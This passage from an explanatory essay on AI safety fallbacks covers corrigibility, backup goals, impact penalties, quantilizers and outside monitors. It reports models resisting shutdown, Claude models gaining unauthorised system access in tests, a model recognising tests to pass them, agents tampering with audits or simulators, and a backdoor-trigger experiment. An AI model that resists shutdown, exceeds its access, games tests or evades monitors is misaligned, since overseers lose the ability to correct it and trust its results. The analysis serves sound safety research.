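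Nayebi proves that such an agent behaves corrigibly in a single round of an off-switch game in which the players don't see everything. For longer games, in which the agent can build other agents and has learned its utility functions only approximately, he proves an upper limit on the probability that it breaks one of the safety rules. He also shows that no program can decide in every case whether a hacked agent will stay safe, although a program can decide whether it will stay safe for a limited number of steps.

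This is probably the closest anyone has come to a proof of corrigibility that meets the 2015 requirements. But the limit on the probability depends on how accurate the learned functions are, including in situations unlike those in training. If the function for switch access leaves out one way of disabling the switch, an agent that gains from disabling it has a reason to find that way. Soares and colleagues made the same objection to penalties, and large weights don't fix this, because they multiply a score that is already wrong.

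### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks it is a mistake to give the agent a task of its own. An agent that wants both to cure cancer and to be corrigible always has a reason to get around its corrigibility. Harms proposes training an agent whose only goal is to keep the people in charge of it informed and able to correct it. It would cure cancer only because they had asked it to.

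Harms argues that an agent with almost the right human values would defend them against correction, including the part that is wrong. An agent that is almost corrigible would let people correct it in most situations, and they could use those opportunities to fix its remaining flaws. He therefore expects small errors in corrigibility to shrink over time, as long as the people in charge are competent and want to remove them. But he accepts that an agent that was only slightly corrigible might remove its corrigibility to protect its other goals.

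How much a near miss matters must depend on where the error lies. If the agent asks too many questions, people can tell it to ask fewer. But if it is mistaken about who is in charge, or about what counts as a correction, it may refuse the instruction that would fix the mistake. For example, an agent that obeys whoever controls a certain account would resist its owners if someone stole the account. Harms's argument works for the first kind of error, but nobody has shown that training mostly produces errors of that kind.

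In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, so there is very little evidence for or against it. He called the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer that companies slow down. Training could fail, and even if it succeeded, a perfectly corrigible agent would have no values of its own that would lead it to refuse a terrible order from the people in charge.

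### How often current models accept shutdown

The available figures are for models from 2025. Thorstad cites a study of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With instructions to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With instructions to prioritize shutdown over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions reduced the rate to zero in three leading models.

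Thorstad sees this as weak evidence that future models would resist when it mattered, since nothing harmful was at stake and most of the trouble came from one model. An urgent request to shut down is also a sign that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about what people want should take it seriously. That is a fair criticism of the claim that capable agents will resist by default. It is less reassuring to someone relying on a guarantee, because the fallback has to work when the agent's goal is wrong, and nobody can say in advance whether that goal will include caring about such requests.

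A 0% result in a test is a different kind of evidence from a proof that the agent has no incentive to resist. The tested models have no explicit utility function, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theorems about agents that have one.

### One error can defeat the proof and the fallback

A guarantee that an agent is corrigible also depends on a proof, a specification, a world model and a decision theory. If the same team uses the same theory for this guarantee and the one about the agent's goals, one mistake can make the agent pursue the wrong goal and also resist correction.

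Armstrong's compensation shows how this could happen. To calculate it, the agent compares what it expects if the button is pressed with what it expects if it isn't, and only one of these will happen. The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can get such comparisons badly wrong even when its logic is sound. If an error like this made the compensation 10 instead of 40, shutting down would be worth 70 and carrying on 100, so the agent would block the button. The decision theory also determines whether the agent builds the mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, because the agent builds it only if it treats the unpressed button as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise, might solve this, but nobody has worked out that part of decision theory.

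The other proposals depend on similar assumptions. The off-switch theorem holds only if the agent has the right prior. Thornley's argument assumes that the agent updates its beliefs on new evidence in the standard way and always gives every possible shutdown time a nonzero probability. We would need a different argument for an updateless agent, which chooses its policy based on its earliest beliefs.

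Shutdown also needs a specification. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button while it is constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. A definition that requires only the original computer to be off would let copies continue elsewhere, and every successor would have the same gap in its specification, as with the thermostat's goal.

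Corrigibility can still make many errors fixable. If the only mistake is in the task's utility function, and the shutdown behaviour doesn't depend on that function, people can stop the agent and correct it. Corrigibility protects much less against a mistake in the decision theory or the world model, so it would be wrong to treat failure of the proof about goals or decision theory and failure of the proof about shutdown as independent and multiply their probabilities. An auditor can list the assumptions behind each proof and mark the ones that both share.

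Carey's small shutdown module would probably have the shortest such list, because it could work without knowing what the agent values. But the agent must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and proving that requires a correct account of how the agent makes decisions.

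## Limiting the harm a wrong goal can do

Even an agent that accepts correction can do a lot of damage before anyone notices that its goal is wrong. Designers might limit that damage by giving the agent a second goal in case the first one fails, penalising it for large side effects, or stopping it from searching too hard for the best action.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues for such "fail-safe" measures in general. For the future to go really well, the right people have to build the first superintelligent AI, work out which values it should have, give it those values, and perhaps also get its decision theory right. Gloor gives no probabilities, but if each of these four steps had an independent 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. Some outcomes in the remaining cases would be much worse than others. Gloor thinks it may be much easier to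 avoid the worst ones than to get everything right, and that people with very different values could support trying to avoid them.

One difficulty is that somebody still has to say which outcomes are the worst. Gloor cares most about preventing suffering. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a survey of ideas that builds on Gloor's argument, notes that measures to prevent suffering would have to detect it or some proxy for it, which would be easier with a technical definition than with vague philosophical descriptions. Gloor's argument is more convincing for measures that don't need a description of the bad outcomes.

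### Backup goals

Gloor suggests giving an agent a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety criteria. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea in a note on backup utility functions. In the summary given in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, the backup goal should be cautious, for example by being averse to risk, so that the agent would rather compromise with other agents than fight them. Such a goal may not be what anyone wants most, but it would be less likely to end in disaster.

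The designers of the hospital agent that maximises registered cures might add a backup goal of keeping the wards running as they are. The backup would take over if auditors found that more than 5% of a sample of registrations were false. This criterion is also a specification, so it can have gaps. If the agent refused to admit patients who are hard to cure, every registration could be genuine and the main goal would stay in force.

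The agent has a reason to avoid the switch, just as it has a reason to resist correction. It expects fewer registrations under the backup goal, so it may tamper with the sample.

Oesterheld proposes writing both goals as branches of one utility function, which counts registrations if the audit passes and scores the state of the wards if it fails. Switching branches then doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent has no reason to delete the backup. But it can still have a reason to influence the audit because, as with the shutdown button, it will try to bring about whichever branch is worth more to it. Making the branches worth the same would be utility indifference again, with the same problems.

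A criterion that the agent gains nothing by influencing would be better. The fire-prevention agent may offer one. When it learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, its utility function gives every plan the same score, and a simple program could detect that. A backup such as "do what the fire brigade asks" could then take over, and the agent wouldn't mind the switch because its main goal would no longer favour any plan. However, this check only catches goals that have stopped making sense, so it would miss a goal like "maximise registered cures", which is wrong but still meaningful.

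Developers can try to train a second-best preference into today's language models, which have no explicit utility function that anyone could edit to add one. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes an experiment on three open models. The researchers first trained each model to give useful answers to harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Then, without the trigger, they trained it to prefer refusing such requests to giving a useless answer, and a useless answer to a useful one. When they brought the trigger back, the models gave highly harmful answers much less often, whereas ordinary refusal training had made almost no difference.

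The method made the models somewhat less likely to refuse in general, although they almost never complied usefully. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the second-best preference. Ryan Greenblatt had suggested a control in which the second choice was a refusal in German. Stastny expected this to work quite well too, because training a model on text it would rarely produce can change its behaviour broadly.

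Gloor has a related proposal for early tests, when nobody expects an AI to become dangerous. Researchers could give the AI a "dummy goal" that is easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI suddenly becomes far more capable than expected. This takes little effort, but it only helps if the AI actually adopts the dummy goal.

### Goals that penalise side effects

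The thermostat's specification left out carbon monoxide because nobody had thought of it. An instruction to warm the room and change as little else as possible would have covered it anyway. *Impact measures* are attractive for this reason. They measure how much an agent changes the world so that designers can subtract a penalty from its score.

One of the earlier proposals, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, measures a plan's impact by comparing two predictions about a few important features of the world, one if the agent follows the plan and one if it does nothing. The impact is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one prediction into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. If a plan raises the chance of losing one neighbouring house from 0 to 30%, its impact on the number of houses is 0.3.

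Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* why penalising impact isn't enough. Suppose an agent has to build a house for a homeless family. The penalty discourages it from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials. But the family's life will change a great deal once they move in, and that counts as impact too. The agent could get a better score by building the house and keeping the family out. A possible repair is to exempt everything that follows from achieving the goal, but that would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house.

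*Attainable utility preservation*, a later method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures changes in what the agent could achieve instead of changes in the world. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which they needn't care about themselves. For each action, they compare how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after taking it with how well it could after doing nothing. The idea is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably has a large effect on the one people really have.

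Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box straight through a room, which breaks a vase, and 8 for going around. It has three auxiliary goals and could score 5 on each after doing nothing. After breaking the vase it could score 0, 5 and 2, a total change of 8. Dividing by the original total of 15 gives a penalty of about 0.53. Going around changes none of these scores, so it has no penalty. If the designers multiply the penalty by 10 before subtracting it from the reward, the short route is worth 10 − 5.3 = 4.7 and the robot goes around. If they multiply it by 1, the short route is worth about 9.5 and the robot breaks the vase. The robot goes around if the multiplier is above 3.75. The penalty also counts increases in ability, so it applies to acquiring power as well as to destroying things.

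In a real task nobody knows the right multiplier in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this as one of the method's three main limitations. The other two are that someone must calculate the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, and that the method gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. In the paper's own version, a set of overseers scores each action, and the multiplier rises after each harmful action and falls after safe ones. This controls the long-run rate of harm, but it needs a default action that is always safe, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The multiplier rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late if nobody survives.

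Even "doing nothing" has several possible meanings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares three:

- **The starting state.** The agent then pays for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to stop other people from changing anything.
- **The world as it would be if the agent had never acted.** This leaves out other people's changes, but the agent can pay for a single action again and again.
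- **Doing nothing at the present step.** Each action counts once and inaction is always free. But a robot that has just knocked a vase off a table pays nothing for letting it fall, and may pay a penalty for catching it.

It isn't obvious which actions count as changes. Most tests of side effects in AI agents cover actions such as deleting a file, and treat reading as harmless or at worst wasteful. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in small worlds where reading something can permanently remove an option they will need later. An impact measure that counted only edits would record no impact from that reading.

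*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures had worked only in simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. Researchers have since tried side-effect penalties on language-model agents, with mixed results. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one team at the expense of another that isn't present. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from helping less. This was easier than measuring impact in general, because the experimenters already knew which harm to penalise.

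### Searching less hard for the best action

An agent with a flawed goal is most dangerous when it finds the best way to achieve it, because the goal is most likely to differ from its makers' intentions when plans are strange and extreme. An agent could instead *satisfice*, meaning that it accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe the weakness of this idea. If an agent has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the requirement.

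In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a baseline probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the baseline's probability (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01), and picks at random from that part.

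This gives a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the utility function. Suppose each action *a* does some hidden harm *c*(*a*), which is never negative, and the baseline takes that action with probability *B*(*a*).

1. The quantilizer discards some actions and keeps others. The part it keeps has a total probability of *q*, so it divides by *q* to make the probabilities add up to 1.
2. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Its probability is at most *B*(*a*)/*q*.
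3. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it is at most the sum of *B*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q*.
4. The sum of *B*(*a*)*c*(*a*) is the baseline's own expected cost. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most that figure divided by *q*.

Suppose a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and any other outcome as 0. If the baseline causes a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions, its expected harm is 0.001. With *q* at 0.01, the limit on the agent's expected harm is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the agent may cause a catastrophe in up to one in ten decisions. That is a lot of risk, but an ordinary maximiser has no such limit, and if the action it ranks highest is catastrophic, it causes a catastrophe every time.

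*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how much the choice of *q* matters. A text generator produces three possible outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores on a flawed measure are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser always picks the rare third output and gets a quality of 0.4, worse than the generator's average of 0.74. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks the third output only 4% of the time and the first one otherwise, for an average of 0.88. With *q* = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80. With *q* = 0.02 the quantilizer always picks the third output, as the maximiser does.

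The proof is short and correct, so an auditor should look at what it assumes. The baseline has to be safe enough, and someone has to know how safe. The baseline also has to contain good solutions often enough. If one person in a million would find a cure for a disease, an agent needs a *q* of about a millionth to find it reliably. The limit then becomes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is useless if the worst possible cost is 1. Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of baseline the main problem with quantilizers.

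The average must also count hidden costs without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose half of the baseline's actions do 10 units of unseen good and the other half do 10 units of unseen harm. The average cost is then zero, but the top 1% of actions could all be harmful.

Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. If each decision has an expected harm of up to 0.1, ten decisions can add up to 1. The limit is weaker still if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose two actions are dangerous only together, and the baseline takes both once in 100,000 occasions. A quantilizer that picks each action separately with *q* = 0.01 can make the pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely, or up to 10%. If it chose the whole plan at once, the figure would be at most 0.1%, but it would have to foresee the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that act repeatedly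 and shows that a computer can find the best policy of this kind efficiently, but the method still needs a safe baseline.

A satisficing agent might also decide that the easiest way to do well enough is to build a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its baseline. If people would build a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because programmers routinely hand their work to AI agents and a baseline copied from their behaviour would include a lot of delegation.

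Giving a quantilizer a baseline that treats all actions as equally likely doesn't solve the problem of power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes such quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses as tending to seek power. Roughly, if most of the available outcomes require the agent to keep its options open, most goals will favour keeping them open, even if the agent doesn't look for the single best outcome.

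Developers of language models already use a similar method, *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes, say, 100 answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as in a single attempt, the same limit as for *q* = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to this method, because the score may be accurate for some features of an answer and arbitrarily wrong for others.

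During training, developers often penalise a model for moving away from the base model it started from. If outputs are scored from 0 to 1 and raising the score is weighted *λ* times as heavily as the penalty, the optimal model is at most *e*^*λ* times as likely as the base model to produce any given output. This limit is about 100 for *λ* = 4.6 and about 10,000 for *λ* = 9.2, because doubling *λ* squares it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of a flawed score grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this process as amplification, in which errors that are rare in the base model become common.

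*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the pressure to optimize a flawed score increases. If more pressure helps at first and later does harm, there is a single best level. Developers have to measure true quality to find that level, and if they could do that reliably, they would have little need for the flawed score.

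*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for very capable agents. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises a fixed goal based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers put an enormous amount of information into that goal. In the paper's example, an agent runs an electricity grid's software and has to reduce outages while passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to pass the tests.

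They also prove a "Goldilocks' law": with only a little information about what people want, some goal and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than having no informed agent. The theorem shows that a good amount exists but doesn't show how to find it. The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the difficulty remains, but human preferences have much more structure than this grouping captures. For example, someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can safely guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too.

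### When almost right is worse than unrelated

A small mistake in an AI's goal can do more harm than a large one. Suppose an AI can fill each of 100 planets with happy people, miserable people or paperclips, which we value at +1, −1 and 0. An AI with the right goal scores 100, and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips scores 0. An AI with the right goal except for one misplaced minus sign scores −100, even though its program looks much closer to the correct one than the paperclip AI's does.

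In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a version of the language model GPT-2 on human ratings when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

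Gloor calls such cases "near misses". A goal might describe human-like beings but misdescribe the conditions that are good for them, so that the AI creates enormous numbers of miserable creatures. An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people would be unlikely to do this deliberately, but it could still cause suffering as a by-product, for example through detailed simulations or wars with other AIs. Gloor's argument therefore doesn't show that near misses are worse on average. Most small errors in a good goal probably make the result only somewhat less good, but the dangerous ones keep the AI focused on people and reverse what it seeks for them.

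Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) provides a scale for such failures. The scale runs from the worst possible result to the best. Between them are the value of deploying no agent and, usually far below that, the "orthogonal" value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If having no agent is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 70 has undone 30% of what people had. The paper is about agents that cause harm as a by-product, so it doesn't define catastrophe by the worst possible result, which represents a malicious agent. The 2019 bug doesn't fit this distinction well, because nobody was malicious but training still pushed the model toward the worst results.

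In an essay on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that would lead to results worse than extinction. One way is to give the AI a limited task instead of a full description of human values. If an error reverses the goal "build this house", the agent may knock houses down, but its goal contains no description of what makes people miserable. A limited task makes the agent less useful, and a capable agent would probably still learn what people value, because it needs to know that to work with them.

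Another suggestion is to add a decoy. Suppose the AI's goal also assigns −1,000 to any planet covered in a particular, pointless kind of crystal. An AI with the correct sign never makes the crystals. If the whole goal is reversed, a planet of misery is worth +1 to the AI and a planet of crystals is worth +1,000, so it makes crystals, and people still lose everything but are not tortured.

The decoy doesn't help if the error affects only the part of the goal about people, because the AI would then still avoid crystals and fill the planets with misery. A strong dislike of crystals could also lead a correctly working AI to devote a lot of resources to preventing anyone else from ever making them, so designers would have to choose something that almost nobody could or would make.

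Decoys resemble *surrogate goals*, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 as a way to deflect threats. Anyone able to hurt people can blackmail an agent that cares about them. If the agent cared even more about preventing crystals from being made, a blackmailer would do better to threaten to make crystals, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* lists later papers on how hard this is to implement and on objections to it.

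A complete sign error should be one of the easiest mistakes to find, because it affects every judgement the agent makes. A few test cases would be enough, such as checking whether the goal ranks a hospital full of recovering patients above one on fire. OpenAI's researchers would have seen the problem in the first few samples if someone had been checking them. Partial reversals, such as Gloor's miserable creatures, are much harder to test for because the goal would get most cases right.

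Weaker optimisation helps with both, since the quantilizer's limit holds for any utility function, including a reversed one. With *q* = 0.01 and a baseline expected harm of 0.001, an agent that ranks every action backwards still has an expected harm of at most 0.1. An impact penalty can also limit the damage if its own sign is right. In OpenAI's case, one bug affected both the reward and the penalty, so designers who rely on a penalty should keep its code separate from the goal's code and test each separately.

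## Monitoring, restricting and stopping the agent from outside

Shutdown rules, backup goals and impact penalties are parts of the agent, so an error in how the agent makes decisions can disable them. An *outside measure* is a fallback that doesn't depend on the agent's own goals, such as a program that watches its actions, a limit on what it can reach, or a person who has to approve its plans. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current when it gets too high, whatever the fault in the appliance.

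Many outside measures move the system into a *safe state*, such as being switched off, in which it can do no further harm. It helps if the agent accepts shutdown, but an outside measure should work even if the agent doesn't.

### Checking the world model at run time

The thermostat's proof assumed that the room never cools while the heater is on. Suppose someone opens a window in January. The thermostat reads 19.6 °C, turns on the heater, and reads 19.3 °C a minute later. The second reading contradicts the world model, and a simple program could detect this while the room is still in the guaranteed range. The program needs no information about windows, because it only checks each reading against the proof's assumption.

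Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar checks for advanced AI systems, and would disable the AI if its world model turned out to be inaccurate. In an earlier thesis for Ammann's programme, written in 2024, David Dalrymple adds that the monitor should mainly check the claims about the environment that appear in the safety proof. A world model can be wrong about many details without affecting the proof, and an alarm for each error would be a nuisance.

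This kind of check finds only false world models. If the heater fills the room with carbon monoxide at a steady 20 °C, every reading fits the model and the check raises no alarm. The check also misses whatever the sensors don't measure, and its alarm can come too late. If the room is at 19.1 °C when the window opens, the next reading might be 18.5 °C, which already violates the specification when it first shows that the model is false.

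Probabilistic models are harder to check, because a single observation rarely refutes them. Suppose a self-driving car's world model assigns a 1% chance to another driver cutting in at any given junction, but drivers have become more aggressive and the true figure is now 5%. An alarm that goes off after two cut-ins in 100 junctions detects the change 96% of the time, but it also goes off 26% of the time when the model is right. Requiring four cut-ins reduces false alarms to 2%, but the alarm then detects the change only 74% of the time. The car also relies on the false model for longer, passing 80 junctions on average before the fourth cut-in, compared with 40 before the second.

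Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They calculate that if the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system with a valid proof meets its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. It is also easier to prove things about short runs. However, ten runs of 100 steps are no safer than one run of 1,000 unless people use what they learn from each run to make corrections before the next.

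### Handing over to a simpler controller

Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trusted backup that can take over and bring the car to a safe state. The standard design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

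*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify.

1. The fast program may rearrange the items on the list, but a verified piece of code prevents it from changing, adding or deleting any.
2. When the fast program finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
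3. If they are, the system uses the result.
4. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is correct no matter how bad the fast program is. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the fast sorting.

We usually can't check an agent's actions in the physical world this way, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still rescue the system after the command. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it could do so.

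Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 80 metres behind a stationary lorry. An AI does the normal driving, and a monitor checks the AI's commands once a second. The car also has a simple controller that can only brake. Braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v*.

1. The AI's first command is to accelerate to 22 metres per second. The car would cover 21 metres in the next second, leaving 59. Stopping from the new speed takes 48.4 metres, so the monitor allows the command.
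2. The AI's next command is to accelerate to 24 metres per second. The car would cover another 23 metres, leaving 36, but stopping would take 57.6. The monitor rejects the command and hands over to the simple controller.
3. The simple controller brakes immediately and stops the car after 48.4 metres, 10.6 metres from the lorry.

The monitor needs no information about why the AI tried to accelerate, so the car would stop whether the cause was a wrong goal, a bad decision theory or a mistake in a proof. But the handover has to happen while recovery is still possible. If the monitor waited until the lorry was 20 metres away, it would still detect the danger, but the car would need more than 40 metres to stop.

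The recoverable region is harder to calculate for more complicated systems. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find it with a kind of proof that the simple controller will keep the system safe if it starts anywhere inside a certain boundary. At each step, the monitor checks whether the system might cross that boundary before the next check. The method is deliberately cautious, so it sometimes hands control to the simple controller unnecessarily.

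Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was designed. The backup uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which are simpler and had been relied on by airlines for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the backup can handle.

A Simplex design still relies on proofs, though about smaller programs. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes the usual requirement that engineers verify both the safety controller and the logic that switches to it. These proofs also need a world model. If the road is wet and braking slows the car by only 3 metres per second every second, stopping from 22 metres per second takes about 81 metres, and the car hits the lorry. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks at run time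 instead of requiring the backup controller to be verified in advance.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup controller that assumes less about the road and has a simpler goal. For example, the main controller might have to obey a whole rulebook, while the backup only has to avoid collisions. Ammann wants to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. This seems wise, since the three can fail together on a wet road even if each program meets its own specification.

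Sha lists three conditions for the design to work. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the code that links them. The simple controller must run in time. It must also work correctly despite all the faults the design is supposed to tolerate.

The first condition is much harder to meet for a capable agent than for flight software. Flight software may interfere with its monitor by accident, for example by overwriting the wrong memory, but the hospital agent that maximises registered cures has an incentive to disable its monitor. Running the monitor on separate hardware helps, as in the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, but the agent must also be unable to gain access to that hardware through the people who maintain it.

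Engineers can get some warning that a Simplex design is failing by recording how much room is left after each handover. If a car used to stop 10 metres short of obstacles and now stops 2 metres short, something has changed. But the records won't show harm that the definition of safety leaves out, such as a car taking its passenger to the wrong city while staying in its recoverable region.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

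Restricting an agent's access requires less knowledge than monitoring it, because a monitor has to recognise dangerous situations. An agent with no internet access can't cause harm over the internet, whatever its goal is.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the extreme case of an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal results. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would have little knowledge of the outside world and little power over it. They suggest using such agents to do the laborious work of verifying other systems. Few jobs allow such tight limits. The hospital agent has to read records and order medicines, and each permission that makes it more useful also gives it another way to do harm.

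A restriction also has to be set up correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since changed its containment and monitoring. An auditor can look for such faults by trying to reach forbidden systems from inside the test environment, and should try again after every configuration change.

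*Staged deployment* limits how many people an error can affect before someone notices it. If the hospital agent makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000, a trial with 100 patients has only a 10% chance of including such a case, but a trial with 3,000 has a 95% chance. The size of each stage should therefore depend on how rare an error the team needs to find. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes that groups with a stake in the system deliberate about acceptable risks and help decide whether each new deployment goes ahead.

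Some errors appear only at full scale. If a trial at one hospital leads it to discharge patients too early, neighbouring hospitals can readmit them, and the trial may look like a success. If every hospital does this at once, the patients have nowhere to go.

Requiring human approval can catch gaps in the specification, because a person compares the agent's plan with what people want and not just with the formal statement. Someone who saw that the thermostat was about to run a faulty gas heater could object even if nobody had written a rule about carbon monoxide. This works only if the person understands the plan and has time to read it. If the hospital's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the hospital needs about 42 people reviewing for eight hours a day.

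Ammann expects AI-driven research to move orders of magnitude faster than people are used to, and wants tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed. Such tools would make review feasible, but people would overlook problems in the actions the tools didn't select. Reviewing a small random sample of those actions would at least help people estimate how much they were missing.

### Testing the agent and reading its internal activity

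Testing can reveal errors anywhere in a guarantee, including ones that nobody has a name for. But passing a test proves little. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis explains that evaluators can be confident a problem exists if they find one, but can't be confident that there are none if they don't. Users may still write prompts that the evaluators didn't try, or connect the model to other software in ways that they didn't consider, and there are far too many combinations to test.

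Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing isn't enough for an agent smarter than people, and that its makers also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. That understanding can be wrong too, so their argument doesn't justify skipping the tests.

Test results also mislead if an agent can tell when it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

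This is one of the best cases for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The tests alone would have given a false result, and the researchers corrected it by examining and changing the model's internal activity. In principle, similar methods could reveal a wrong goal before the agent acts on it, which no check on its behaviour can do. They work only if researchers can find the relevant signals and interpret them correctly. Failures are hard to notice, because a tool that has missed a bad goal gives the same result as one that has examined a harmless agent. Researchers can train a model with a known flaw and see whether the tool finds it, but flaws that arise on their own may look different.

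For now, interpretability tools can only supplement other safeguards. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to Lindsey, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

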